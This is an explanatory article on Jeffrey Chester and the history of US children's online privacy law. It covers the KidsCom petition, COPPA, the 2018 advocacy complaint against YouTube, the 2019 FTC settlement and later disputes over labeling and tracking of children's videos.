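# Jeffrey Chester, the 2018 YouTube Children's Privacy Complaint and AI-Driven Marketing to Children

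## Who is Jeffrey Chester, and what does US law say about collecting children's data?

Jeffrey Chester is an American consumer advocate and the executive director of the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a small nonprofit in Washington, DC, that campaigns on digital privacy and marketing. In April 2018, CDD and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (CCFC), now called Fairplay, filed a complaint against Google with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. They accused Google of collecting data from children on YouTube without their parents' consent. Google settled in September 2019 for $170 million, a penalty Chester called "paltry" in CDD's *Advocates Who Filed the Privacy Complaint Against Google/YouTube Laud Improvements* (2019). The complaint was based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which Chester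 had campaigned for two decades earlier.

### From KidsCom to COPPA

Chester worked as an investigative reporter and filmmaker, and in the 1980s he co-directed the campaign that led Congress to create the Independent Television Service for public TV. In 1991 he and media scholar Kathryn Montgomery founded the Center for Media Education (CME), with Montgomery as president and Chester as executive director. The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) followed in 2001, according to its own history, although Chester's official biography treats the two bodies as one organization founded in 1991. Montgomery taught at American University from 2003 to 2018 and then joined CDD's staff, where she is research director. In *Grappling with digital food and beverage marketing to youth* (2025), an interview with both of them on the podcast The Leading Voices in Food, Chester said that he follows the advertising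 trade press, where companies describe their plans for reaching young people quite openly.

CME began applying that method to the web almost as soon as the web carried advertising. In March 1996, it submitted a report called *Web of Deception* to the FTC (Center for Media Education, 1996). The report had chapters on prizes and surveys that got children to give personal details, on tracking, and on "microtargeting", its term for tailoring a sales pitch to an individual child. On May 13, 1996, CME petitioned the FTC to take action against a single website. CDD's 2019 statement credits that filing to Chester and Angela Campbell, a Georgetown University lawyer who later served as lead counsel on the YouTube complaint.

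The website was KidsCom, then run by SpectraCom, and the FTC (1997) described it in a reply to Montgomery and Chester. KidsCom billed itself as a "Communications Playground" for children aged 4 to 15. To enter, children had to fill out a survey asking for their name, sex, birthday, e-mail address, home address, family size and school grade. They could then earn "KidsKash" points, redeemable for prizes, by answering questions about the products they liked. SpectraCom advertised the site to companies in a brochure as a quick way to do market research. A pen-pal service passed children's first names, ages, e-mail addresses and interests to other registered users.

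FTC staff took fourteen months to answer, and their letter of July 15, 1997, largely agreed with CME. They concluded that KidsCom had likely violated Section 5 of the FTC Act, which generally bans unfair and deceptive practices. They considered it deceptive to tell children that their answers would earn them points without telling parents that the answers would be used for marketing research. They also considered it likely unfair to release a child's identifiable details without notifying a parent and giving them a chance to refuse, since an adult posing as a child could have used the pen-pal service to make contact. The staff also objected to product "endorsements" that were in substance ads. But they recommended no enforcement because KidsCom had changed its practices, they had found no evidence that it released identifiable data to outside marketers, and so many other sites were collecting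 information from children that a public statement of principles seemed more useful. The FTC announced that the commissioners had voted 4-1 to release the letter, and that the views in it were those of the staff and did not bind the Commission.

Staff addressed CME's concern about tracking and microtargeting only in a footnote, which said that KidsCom used no cookies, kept no log of what a given computer did on the site, and tailored no advertising to individual children. CME had thus raised concerns in the 1990s about the practice at the center of the 2018 complaint, although KidsCom was not yet doing it.

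CDD has long maintained that the petition led to COPPA. The petition looks like an important cause, though it would be hard to show that there would have been no law without it. The Center for Digital Democracy (2015) made the claim more carefully, writing that the law codified principles from the KidsCom letter, and the texts largely support this. The letter set out what a notice to parents should contain and required consent before a site released a child's identifiable data. COPPA went further by requiring consent before collection, and it gave the FTC civil penalties to enforce the rule. The fourteen-month exchange also gave Congress a worked example. But CME was not alone in pressing the issue. The FTC had been holding public workshops on online privacy since April 1995, and its letter cited a 1997 survey in which 97 percent of parents objected to sites that took children's names and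 addresses and then rented or sold them.

After Congress passed COPPA in 1998, the Center for Media Education (1999) led a coalition, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Education Association, in commenting on the FTC's draft of the rule implementing the law. The rule took effect in April 2000, according to the FTC's later revision, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013).

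### What COPPA required in 2018

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contains the version of the rule in force when CDD and CCFC filed their complaint. The rule defines a child as anyone under 13 and applies to operators of commercial websites and online services. It can cover an operator in two main ways.

The first is to run a service, "or portion thereof," that is directed to children. The FTC decides whether a service is child-directed by looking at its subject matter, animated characters, music, the age of the people shown, the presence of child celebrities, the advertising, and evidence about the actual and intended audience. No single factor is decisive. The phrase "or portion thereof" matters a lot for a site as large as YouTube, because a service with a mostly adult audience can still contain a part that COPPA covers.

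The second way is to have actual knowledge of collecting personal information from a child. A related provision covers companies that collect data through somebody else's content. An advertising network, for example, counts as child-directed if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting information directly from users of a child-directed site. In its 2013 explanation, the FTC said a company would usually have this knowledge if the content's maker told it that the content was for children, or if one of the company's representatives recognized that it was. The agency had first proposed holding companies liable if they had "reason to know," but dropped this looser test after industry objected that it would force companies to investigate every site they dealt with.

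It was not obvious how these rules applied to a video platform, and both Google and its critics could find support in the same FTC document. In it, the FTC exempted app stores that only give the public access to other people's children's apps, and in a note about uploaded photos and videos it named YouTube as an example of a general audience site. But it also warned that a platform is still responsible if it collects personal information directly from children.

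Before an operator collects children's information, COPPA requires it to post a clearly labeled notice of its practices regarding children, with a link on its home page and wherever it collects their information. The operator must also make reasonable efforts to send a notice directly to the parent, and must obtain verifiable parental consent by a method reasonably calculated to ensure that the person consenting is the parent. Acceptable methods include a signed form, a card payment that generates a notice to the account holder, a call to trained staff, or a check of government identification. An operator that uses the data only internally may get consent by e-mail with a follow-up confirmation. Parents can agree to collection while refusing disclosure to third parties, and they can later ask to see what the operator holds and have it deleted.

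A service that appeals to children but does not treat them as its main audience may ask visitors their age and apply the parental requirements only to those who say they are under 13. It must not collect any personal information before asking. A site that lets people watch without registering, and collects data from them as they watch, cannot meet that condition.

The FTC's *Adjustments to Civil Penalty Amounts* (2018) raised the maximum civil penalty from $40,654 to $41,484 per violation on January 22, 2018, less than three months before the YouTube complaint. The FTC (2019) raised it again the following February, to $42,530, which is why later documents in the case use a different number. The COPPA rule does not define a single violation, so the largest possible fine depends on whether one counts children, days or something else.

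### Why a cookie number counts as personal information

Suppose a four-year-old opens a video site on the family tablet without signing in and plays "The Wheels on the Bus." Nobody has typed a name or an age, but the tablet still sends the site its IP address, the number that routes data back to it. The site can also store a cookie containing an ID number, which the browser will return on the next visit. If the child watches a toy review the following day, the site can file both views under the same ID. An advertising network can extend the record to other sites. When the tablet loads an unrelated page with the network's ads, the network reads its ID again and can pick a toy ad based on what the child watched earlier.

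The ID in this example is a persistent identifier, and an advertisement chosen this way is behavioral advertising. A toy advertisement placed next to the nursery rhyme just because small children watch nursery rhymes is contextual advertising. The child might see the same doll either way, but only behavioral advertising requires a company to build a record of the viewer's history.

The original COPPA rule covered a persistent identifier only when an operator associated it with information that identified a person, so it would largely not have covered the signed-out child in the example. The FTC announced a revised rule in December 2012, which took effect on July 1, 2013. The revised rule treated a persistent identifier as personal information by itself if it could be used to recognize a user over time and across different websites or services.

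Most commenters opposed the proposal. COPPA lets the FTC add to the list of personal information any identifier that permits "the physical or online contacting of a specific individual," and companies including Facebook and Microsoft argued that a cookie or device number reaches only a device, which several people might share. The FTC replied that a specific individual is using the device at any given moment, and that the premise of behavioral advertising is to show that person an ad suited to their perceived preferences. It added that families also share home addresses and telephone numbers, which Congress had put on the list.

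The second answer seems to me's the stronger of the two as a reading of the statute.

The second answer is the stronger reading of the statute. The first depends on treating the delivery of an advertisement as a form of contact. That is a fair description of what advertisers pay for, but perhaps not what Congress had in mind in 1998.

Facebook and Google raised the more practical objection that sites would have to collect more information about their users to get parents' consent. The FTC's main concession was an exception for "support for the internal operations" of a service. An operator that collects only a persistent identifier, and solely for this purpose, doesn't have to notify parents or ask for their consent. The permitted uses include keeping the service running, analyzing how it performs, authenticating users, personalizing content, protecting security, serving contextual advertising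 and limiting how often the same ad appears. The operator may not use the information to contact a specific individual, including through behavioral advertising, to build a profile of that individual, or for any other purpose.

So the video site in the example could use the tablet's ID to recognize it and avoid showing the same contextual ad ten times, but it would need a parent's consent to use the ID to build a profile and target ads at the child.

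"Personalizing content" is the loosest item on the list. The FTC said it meant things like saved game scores and a child's choice of character, but the rule's wording has no such limit. During the drafting, Campbell's clinic at Georgetown, the Institute for Public Representation, warned that the exception might allow many identifiers that serve targeted marketing. The dispute continued when the Center for Digital Democracy (2024) asked the FTC to exclude personalization that maximizes engagement, and the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) revised the definition of internal operations again.

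### The filings before 2018

CDD and CCFC had been complaining to the FTC about Google for three years before they filed a COPPA complaint over YouTube. Google launched YouTube Kids, a separate app for young children, in February 2015. On April 7 the two groups and several allies, including the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, submitted the Center for Digital Democracy's *Request for Investigation into Google's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2015). The law firm Mintz (2015) reported that the groups had gathered their evidence by downloading the app onto one Android and two Apple devices and watching what it offered.

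They objected that the app mixed advertising with programs in ways that a small child could not tell apart. The Los Angeles Times' *YouTube Kids app exposes children to too many ads, some groups say* (2015) noted branded material from McDonald's, Mattel and Hasbro, and reported the coalition's comparison with television, where federal limits on advertising to children date from the 1970s. Consumer Watchdog, one of the signatories, pointed to supposedly amateur videos of toys and candy, whose creators had undisclosed ties to the products' manufacturers. In the Center for Digital Democracy's release, Chester said that children deserved protection "regardless of the 'screen' they use," and that new policies would have to cover phones, games and social media as well.

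On November 24, 2015, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood and CDD filed a supplement to the April complaint with the FTC, in which they argued that Google's changes to the app had not fixed the problems.

Their filing of October 21, 2016, focused on the people making the videos rather than the app. With Public Citizen, another advocacy group, they accused Google, Disney's Maker Studios, AwesomenessTV and two other companies of directing influencer marketing at children. In this kind of marketing, a popular YouTube personality promotes a product in what looks like ordinary entertainment. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Federal Trade Commission Must Stop "Influencer" Marketing Targeting Kids on YouTube* described the videos as advertisements that masquerade as content. CME had made much the same charge about KidsCom's product endorsements twenty years earlier.

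These filings relied on the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and dealt mainly with what children saw. The groups' complaint of April 9, 2018 focused instead on the data Google recorded about child viewers, and relied on a statute that required companies to get a parent's permission first.

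## What did the 2018 complaint charge, and what did the 2019 settlement require?

Twenty-one other organizations joined CDD and CCFC in the filing, including Common Sense, Consumers Union, Public Citizen and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Students and lawyers at Campbell's Georgetown clinic drafted the complaint. In the groups' press release, Fairplay's *Advocates Say Google’s YouTube Violates Federal Children’s Privacy Law* (2018), Chester said that Google claimed YouTube was only for people 13 and older but "deliberately lured young people into an ad-filled digital playground."

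In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Request to Investigate Google’s YouTube Online Service and Advertising Practices*, the groups argued that COPPA covered YouTube both because parts of it were child-directed and because Google had actual knowledge that it was collecting children's data. They also argued that Google collected this data without notifying parents or getting their consent.

### Were parts of YouTube aimed at children?

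The groups started with Google Preferred, an advertising product that let large advertisers pay a premium to appear on the top 5 percent of YouTube's content, which Google had sorted into thirteen themed lineups. They argued that one lineup, renamed "Parenting & Family" from "Family and Children's Interests," still consisted almost entirely of channels for young children. Their main example was ChuChuTV Nursery Rhymes & Kids Songs, which had over 15 million subscribers and described its purpose as teaching kids rhymes, colors, shapes and numbers. Its bright animation and simple, repetitive songs matched several of the factors the FTC uses to identify a child-directed service.

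Google's terms of service prohibited children under 13 from using YouTube, but the FTC had said in 2013 that a service with the look and feel of one made for children counts as child-directed even if its operator claims otherwise.

Because a few channels could have been hand-picked, the groups also analyzed the whole lineup as of October 2017. They took Google's list of 305 channels and used YouTube's programming interface to download details of more than 290,000 videos. These included tags, the keywords that uploaders add to help people find a video. After reviewing the most common tags, the groups chose five "flag terms" (toy, child, kid, baby and toddler, with their variants) and counted the videos that had at least one. They found 204,500, or 69.5 percent of the lineup. The share was about 80 percent among the most-viewed quarter of videos and 82 percent among the most-viewed tenth. On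 LittleBabyBum, a nursery rhyme channel, it was 98.7 percent.

Tags are decent evidence of what an uploader thinks a video is about and who might search for it. Google also had the tags in its own systems and could have run the same count. But tags don't show who watched. A mother reviewing strollers might use "baby" and "toddler," and an adult collector might use "toy." The count would also miss a cartoon tagged only with its characters' names. It is hard to know how large these errors are, because the groups picked their terms after seeing the data and did not report having people watch a sample of the videos to check the results. The 69.5 percent figure also can't be applied to YouTube as a whole, since Google had already selected these channels for a family-themed lineup.

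These problems matter less because COPPA applies to a child-directed "portion" of a service, and ChuChuTV is clearly child-directed. The tag analysis was more useful for showing that there were many child-directed videos and that they were among the most popular in a lineup Google sold at a premium.

### How many children were watching?

The groups' most quoted statistic was that 80 percent of American children aged 6 to 12 used YouTube every day. It came from a 2017 survey by the market research firm Smarty Pants, but the groups seem to have miscalculated it. Smarty Pants found that 96 percent of these children knew of YouTube, that 90 percent of those who knew of it used it, and that 83 percent of those users did so daily. The groups multiplied 96 percent by 83 percent and left out the 90 percent. Multiplying all three gives about 72 percent.

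The groups included the middle step when they estimated how many children were affected. They multiplied 96 percent by 90 percent and applied the result to about 28.7 million children, which gave just under 25 million. The estimate is rough because the population figure was for ages 5 to 11 and the survey was for ages 6 to 12. It also leaves out nearly all preschoolers, the natural audience for nursery rhymes, so the groups thought it was probably too low. They described this estimate of how many children used YouTube as the number whose personal information Google had collected, which follows only if Google collected information from every viewer.

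In another survey, by Common Sense, 71 percent of parents of children up to age 8 said their children watched YouTube's main site or app, compared with 24 percent for YouTube Kids. This suggests that the children's app had not drawn young viewers away from the main service.

### What did Google know?

The groups argued that Google met both tests for actual knowledge in the FTC's 2013 guidance. They said that channel owners had told Google, through their "About" pages, that their content was for children. This is the weaker argument, since channel owners write "About" pages for viewers, and Google could have replied that nobody had communicated anything to it directly.

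The groups had better evidence that Google's representatives recognized children's content. In 2015 Malik Ducard, YouTube's global head of family and learning, gave a keynote at MIPJunior, a trade convention for children's television. He talked about *Thomas the Tank Engine*, *Sesame Street* and LittleBabyBum's large audience on YouTube. In an interview that year he said viewing time in the family category had grown 200 percent in a year, compared with about 50 percent for YouTube overall. Don Anderson, who ran children's partnerships in the Asia-Pacific region, explained the success of "kidfluencer" channels by saying that "children like to watch their own."

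Some of these remarks promoted YouTube Kids, which Google could cite as proof that it had given families an alternative. But Google used algorithms and human reviewers to select the app's videos from the main site, and left the originals there. In January 2018, after complaints about disturbing videos featuring familiar cartoon characters, Google had also announced that people would screen every video in Google Preferred. The groups argued that these screeners necessarily knew which videos were for children.

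The groups expected Google to point to its age gate. YouTube refused to create an account for anyone who entered a birth date showing they were under 13, and it blocked a second attempt with a different date. But COPPA's exception for services that screen by age did not fit YouTube, because anyone, including young children, could watch without signing up or encountering the gate, and the groups said YouTube collected IP addresses and device identifiers from viewers without accounts.

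### What data did Google collect?

For this part of the case, the groups relied mainly on Google's privacy policy. In it, Google disclosed that it collected device identifiers, phone numbers and location data, and that it used cookies to link people's activity across sites and show them more relevant ads. Google gave the example that someone who watched baking videos on YouTube might see more baking ads. The policy did not mention children, so the groups inferred that Google treated them like everyone else.

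They also cited Juniper Downs, YouTube's director of public policy, who had testified to a British parliamentary committee in February 2018. When a member asked how YouTube distinguished adult viewing from child viewing, she answered that it didn't look at the difference and that it based recommendations on the current video or a signed-in user's watch history. The groups used her answer, which was about recommendations, to support a claim about advertising.

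The filing's screenshots showed Barbie ads next to children's videos and "barbie doll dream house" as a suggested keyword in AdWords, Google's tool for buying ads. This proves that advertisers could reach children on YouTube, but a Barbie ad beside a toy video could just as well be contextual advertising, which COPPA allows without parental consent. The filing included no recording of the data that left a device while a child watched. From the outside, the groups could show what Google said it did with viewers' data in general, but not what it did on a particular children's channel.

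YouTube's home page had no link to a children's privacy policy, and Google did not try to notify parents or obtain verifiable parental consent.

### Google's reply

Google answered that the main site was not meant for children. Schwartz (2018), in *YouTube Accused of Targeting Children With Ads, Violating Federal Privacy Law*, quoted a YouTube spokesperson as saying that this was why the company had invested in YouTube Kids, an alternative "specifically designed for children." The company promised to review the complaint and see whether it could improve. Spangler (2018), in *YouTube Illegally Tracks Data On Kids, Groups Claim In FTC Complaint*, reported that Google also said it required account holders to be at least 13 and disabled accounts when it learned a user was younger, and that its policies barred advertisers from aiming personalized ads at children under 13.

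These answers covered people who had accounts and advertisers who set out to target children, but not a child watching ChuChuTV without signing in, or an advertiser whose ads reached that child because of earlier browsing. EPIC's Sam Lester told Schwartz that a company showing targeted ads on a nursery rhyme channel knows it is targeting kids.

### Which allegations did the regulators adopt?

Within months, the FTC had drafted a complaint and proposed order, which agency lawyer Peder Magee sent to Google's outside counsel on September 10, 2018, according to e-mails in the FTC's investigation file. Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, signed the final version on April 25, 2019. The FTC and the New York attorney general, Letitia James, announced the settlement on September 4, and a federal judge entered the order six days later. In its announcement, the FTC thanked the groups for a petition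 "providing valuable information."

The regulators adopted the core of the groups' case, alleging that YouTube carried child-directed channels, that Google knew this, and that it collected persistent identifiers from those channels' viewers for behavioral advertising without notice or consent. The groups had also named phone numbers and location, but the FTC described the personal information at issue only as persistent identifiers.

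The regulators also had evidence that the groups could not have obtained and that the Barbie screenshots did not provide. In their court complaint, the FTC and New York alleged that Google turned on behavioral advertising by default on every channel that carried ads, using the viewer's cookie or mobile advertising identifier. Channel owners could switch it off from January 2016, but Google warned next to the checkbox that doing so might significantly reduce their revenue.

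The evidence of Google's knowledge was also stronger. Google had told the toy company Mattel that YouTube led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11. In a presentation to Hasbro, another toy company, it called YouTube the new "Saturday Morning Cartoons." It rated videos by age, with a "Y" category for ages 0 to 7. Yet when an advertising company asked about COPPA, a Google employee replied that YouTube had no users under 13 and that "no COPPA compliance is needed." The FTC added that several channel owners had told Google their content was for children, which is much closer to direct communication than an "About" page.

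The groups had argued first that Google was responsible because parts of YouTube were child-directed. The regulators instead treated each commercial children's channel as its own online service, with the channel's owner as an operator under COPPA. Google was liable because it had actual knowledge that it was collecting data from the users of those services. *FTC, YouTube, and Kids’ Privacy*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, noted that the FTC did not allege that YouTube as a whole was directed to children. The law firm ZwillGen called the case the first to enforce the FTC's 2013 warning that platforms are responsible for data they themselves collect from children.

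This theory affected creators, who were not part of the case. In a statement reproduced by LexBlog, a legal publishing site, the FTC warned them that they faced strict liability, meaning that the agency did not have to prove they intended to break the law. Google's liability still depended on what it knew.

### What did the order require?

Google agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC as a civil penalty and $34 million to New York as compensation for its residents. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The rest of the FTC's consent order covered Google's conduct, and most of it applied from January 2020, four months after the judge entered the order.

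The settlement required Google to build a system for channel owners to mark their content as directed to children, and to tell them clearly that they had to do so. Google also had to give annual COPPA training to the employees who manage its relationships with channel owners. For child-directed content, it had to follow COPPA's notice and consent rules, which were already law.

The labeling system was new, and the legal blog Inside Privacy described it as "fencing-in" relief, a term for requirements that go beyond existing law. The system suited a case based on actual knowledge, because once an owner labels a video, Google can't say it didn't know. But the order did not require Google to look for videos that owners had failed to label. FTC commissioners Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025) traced YouTube's "Made for Kids" label to this settlement in a statement on Disney, which later agreed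 to pay $10 million over FTC allegations that it had failed to label videos properly.

The order also barred Google from using, disclosing or benefiting from personal information it had already collected from viewers of children's content. The ban covered only content that owners labeled within 60 days of the January deadline, and it did not require Google to delete anything. Google also had to file a sworn compliance report after one year and create compliance records for ten years.

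### What did Google volunteer?

In *An update on kids and data protection on YouTube*, published on the day of the announcement, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, promised several changes that the order did not spell out. YouTube would treat anyone watching children's content as a child, regardless of age, and would limit data collection to what it needed to run the service. It would stop showing personalized ads on this content and turn off comments and notifications. It would use machine learning to find children's videos that their owners had not labeled, and it would spend $100 million over three years on original children's programming.

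Google had more freedom over some of these changes than others. The order allowed behavioral advertising to children if their parents consented, but getting consent for every signed-out viewer of a nursery rhyme video would be very hard, so ending personalized ads was the practical way to comply. Comments raised a similar problem because COPPA counts letting a child post identifiable information publicly as collecting it.

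Google probably went further than it had to by including adults. COPPA has a narrow exception for some users whose earlier registration indicates that they are not children, and Google might have tried to use it to keep personalized ads for some signed-in adults. Instead, Google would treat parents and toddlers watching ChuChuTV the same way. Consumer Reports pointed out that both could still see contextual ads.

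The detection software was a clearer addition because, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum noted, the settlement did not require it. The software partly made up for the order's reliance on channel owners, who stood to lose advertising revenue by labeling their videos honestly. Google also told CDD and CCFC that it would apply its changes to data collection and targeted marketing worldwide, according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *FTC complaints filed by Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood*.

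The $100 million fund in Wojcicki's announcement was unrelated to COPPA compliance. CDD and CCFC had proposed a fund of that size in a June 2019 letter to the FTC, two months after Google signed the order. They wanted it to pay for noncommercial children's programming, with Google having no influence over who received the money. Wojcicki's announcement included neither condition.

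## Did the settlement fall short, as Chester said?

Chester objected to more than the size of the fine. On June 25, 2019, ten weeks before the announcement, he, Josh Golin of CCFC and Campbell sent the FTC's five commissioners a list of terms they wanted in a consent order. The list appears in the Center for Digital Democracy's *FTC must impose maximum fine* (2019). Google had signed the order two months earlier, so the commissioners would have had to reopen the deal to meet these demands.

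| What the groups asked for | What the order contained |
|---|---|
| A 20-year consent decree | A permanent injunction, with compliance notices and new records for ten years |
| Destruction of all data from children under 13, including inferences drawn from it | A ban on using old data from viewers of videos that owners labeled by a deadline, but no deletion |
| Children's videos moved to a separate platform without recommendations, autoplay or product placement | Children's videos still on the main site, with a label |
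| Annual independent audits, published without redactions | One sworn report from Google after a year, and more if the FTC or New York asked |
| The maximum civil penalty, and forfeiture of gains | $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York |
| Civil penalties for managers who knowingly allowed the violations | No individual defendants |

The order restricts Google for longer than the groups asked, but on every other request they got less than they wanted or nothing. Senator Ed Markey, COPPA's author, also called for deletion and annual public audits, according to EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019).

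Yet in a later post in *CDD Filings*, CDD and CCFC called the FTC's decision "in many ways" historic and named the end of personalized ads on children's videos as the most important safeguard. The post also credited the FTC with changes that Google had volunteered, such as software to find unlabeled children's videos and a recommendation algorithm revised to promote "quality" programming. If Google dropped either of these, the FTC could not use the order to bring it back.

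### Was $170 million too little?

Chester compared the fine with the nearly $137 billion that Google took in during 2018. It was about 0.12 percent of that, or eleven hours of revenue. The groups also cited a report that YouTube earned $750 million a year from children's content, so the fine equaled less than three months of that income. It came to $6.80 for each of the 25 million children in the groups' 2018 estimate. Before the announcement, when press reports put the fine at $150 million to $200 million, CDD's deputy director, Katharina Kopp, called such an amount "woefully low" in *Google YouTube FTC COPPA Settlement* (2019).

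At the other extreme, counting one violation per child at $41,484 would have produced a fine of about $1 trillion, more than seven times Google's revenue for the year. No court would have imposed that, because the law requires judges to consider a company's ability to pay and to stay in business, along with its culpability and record. On the day of the settlement, the groups said that the FTC could easily have sought "tens of billions." A $10 billion fine would have required about 241,000 violations, or one for every hundred children. But the FTC had never litigated a COPPA case to a penalty, so nobody knew how a judge would count violations.

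These comparisons suggest that the fine would have little effect on Google. The commissioners disagreed about whether Google had still profited from the violations, and they approved the settlement 3-2, with both Democrats opposed. One of the two, Rohit Chopra, estimated Google's gains in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) by projecting the behavioral advertising revenue in the FTC's evidence over the full period of the violations. He concluded that Google had made more than it would pay. He thought the estimate was conservative because it left out the costs Google had avoided by not complying and the value of children's data to its other products. He also argued that a penalty should be a multiple of the gains. In a 2012 privacy case, the FTC had obtained $22.5 million from Google over estimated gains of $4 million, and a similar multiple in the YouTube case would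 have meant a penalty in the billions.

In *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson* (2019), FTC chairman Joseph Simons and commissioner Christine Wilson agreed that a penalty should exceed the gains, but said this one did. They counted only behavioral advertising on channels that Google actually knew were for children, and said the FTC would have to prove that knowledge channel by channel. They added that the settlement was almost 30 times the largest earlier COPPA penalty, and that Google would also have to pay for a labeling system no other platform had to build. They did not want to "gamble the protection of children now" on winning more in court years later. Chopra called this a false choice, because in his view the FTC had opened negotiations too low. The e-mails in the FTC's file can't settle the point, because although Google's lawyer thanks the agency's staff in one of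 them for a note about "the amount," the figure does not appear.

The FTC blacked out the dollar figures in Chopra's dissent, and the majority published none of its own, so outsiders can make only a rough check. This one assumes that the $750 million was the total advertisers paid and that YouTube kept its usual 45 percent. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a study of the settlement's effects, cites two papers in which ad prices on ordinary websites fell 52 percent without third-party cookies. If prices on children's videos would have fallen as much, behavioral advertising earned Google about an extra $175 million a year from those videos, slightly more than the whole settlement. That estimate covers a single year, and COPPA had covered persistent identifiers since July 2013. The true figure could be higher if the $750 million was YouTube's own share, or lower if it included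 viewers abroad or if the premium for behavioral ads was smaller, as some research has found.

By this calculation, Google probably profited from tracking children even after paying the settlement. The majority could still be right about the smaller sum the FTC could have proved in court. Chester's criticism is therefore stronger as a point about deterrence than as a prediction of what a judge would have awarded.

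He also faulted the FTC for not holding executives responsible "for the roles they played." Chopra noted that the government had named several executives in a COPPA settlement with a small company a few months earlier, but said it was unclear to him whether Wojcicki or Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had known of the violations. The public evidence doesn't establish what roles they played, and Chopra objected that the FTC had left the question unanswered.

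Parents later won some money of their own. In October 2019, Nichole Hubbard filed a class action against Google, which a judge dismissed in 2020 because COPPA gives private citizens no right to sue. An appeals court revived the case, and in 2025 Google agreed to pay $30 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Privacy Daily's *Google, YouTube to Pay $30M to Resolve Children's Privacy Lawsuit* (2025). The court gave final approval in January 2026 and awarded the lawyers $9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gets Final Nod to End YouTube Young Viewer Privacy Suit* (2026). The lawyers expected about a million valid claims, worth $20 to $30 each. The case covered children who watched between July 2013 and April 2020, according to the law firm Stoll Berne's *Judge Approves $30M Settlement with Google Over Children’s YouTube Data Collection*, so it is little evidence of how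 Google has behaved since its 2019 settlement with the FTC.

### Could the FTC rely on creators to label their videos?

Chester said he became "alarmed" when FTC commissioners asked about letting creators simply flag their own content, according to The Hill's *Critics seek tough punishment for YouTube over kids’ privacy*. On July 3, 2019, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood and Center for Digital Democracy (2019) sent the commissioners a second letter arguing against the idea. They had run Ghostery, a browser extension that detects trackers, on ChuChuTV's channel page and three of its most popular videos, and found nine advertising trackers, six of them Google's. This was closer to direct evidence than anything in the 2018 complaint, although detecting a tracker does not show what a company does with the data.

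The letter's main argument was based on Google's app store. Google required the apps in its children's program to comply with COPPA, but computer scientists who tested 5,855 popular free children's apps found that a majority were potentially violating it. Many of the apps contained advertising software with a setting to turn off tracking, but their developers either had not used it or had set it up wrongly. The groups expected YouTube creators to do no better, especially given Google's warning about lost revenue.

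Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenting commissioner, based her dissent on the same incentive. Slaughter (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, expected toy companies such as Mattel and Hasbro to label honestly, because they earn most of their money from toys and would be easy to catch. She worried about the rest of YouTube's 23 million or more channels, many of them small or outside the United States. She wanted the order to require a "technological backstop," software that would find unlabeled children's videos and turn off behavioral advertising on them. She thought YouTube could build it because the company already sorted videos by age group. She compared an order without this backstop to a fence with three sides. She also feared that Google would defend itself by citing a creator's false label as evidence that it had not known a video was for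 children.

Simons and Wilson shared her concern about creators' incentives but called a required backstop an "empty gesture." They said Google could satisfy the order with a half-hearted system and the software would wrongly flag videos meant for older viewers. They planned a sweep of YouTube channels instead. For foreign channels, the FTC could send a warning letter and give YouTube a copy, which would help prove that YouTube knew.

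Google then voluntarily built a version of the backstop, and the FTC's 2025 case against Disney shows something of how it worked. The FTC alleged that Disney labeled whole channels rather than individual videos, so children's videos on channels marked "not made for kids" got the wrong label by default. In mid-2020 YouTube told Disney that it had relabeled more than 300 Disney videos, including some from *Frozen*, *Toy Story* and *Mickey Mouse*. The FTC said Disney kept its policy and went on mislabeling videos.

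The Disney case supports both parts of Slaughter's argument. YouTube could detect many mislabeled videos, and creators' labels were unreliable even at a large American company with much to lose. The case also fits the groups' warning about shifting the burden to creators, since Disney paid the $10 million penalty while YouTube, which ran the ads and took a share of the revenue, was not a defendant. By some creators' accounts, Simons and Wilson were right about false positives. Tubefilter's *Disney fined $10 million for failing to label YouTube videos* (2025) reports that some people who make videos about toys, games and animation for older audiences have complained that YouTube wrongly treats them as children's content.

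Correctly labeling a video "made for kids" protects children only if YouTube then treats the video as it promised. In August 2023 Adalytics, a firm that analyzes online advertising, questioned whether YouTube did. Its report, *Are YouTube Advertisers Inadvertently Harvesting Data From Millions of Children?*, described advertising cookies that YouTube appeared to set on the devices of people watching these videos. According to public documentation, some of these cookies were for advertising, and Adalytics made no claim about whether they had any other use.

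Google's vice president for ads replied the next day that Google used the cookies only for purposes COPPA allows, such as preventing fraud and limiting how often an ad appears, and never to personalize ads on these videos (Taylor, 2023, *Our strict privacy standards around made for kids content*).

Adalytics then published results from test campaigns in *Is there evidence of behaviorally targeted / “personalized” ads*. In one campaign, Google's reports showed that every ad ran on a made-for-kids channel and reached viewers through audience categories such as "Business Travelers." The groups asked the FTC to investigate. Google reran the tests and offered two explanations. A channel labeled as made for kids can contain videos that are not, and one nursery rhyme channel in the test also carried a Hindu devotional video labeled as not made for kids. Google also said it can assign an audience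 category from the content of similar videos, without using a viewer's history.

Both explanations are possible, and neither Adalytics nor the groups could rule either out from reports that covered whole channels. Business travelers are still an odd audience for a toy channel, and only Google's internal records could show why they appeared. An independent auditor could have examined those records, and under the terms the groups proposed in June 2019, the FTC would have published the results within 30 days. The order lets the FTC demand documents and testimony from Google on 14 days' notice but does not require the agency to publish what it learns. Of the groups' unmet demands, the public audit may have mattered most for resolving later disputes.

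### Did the order change what YouTube recommends?

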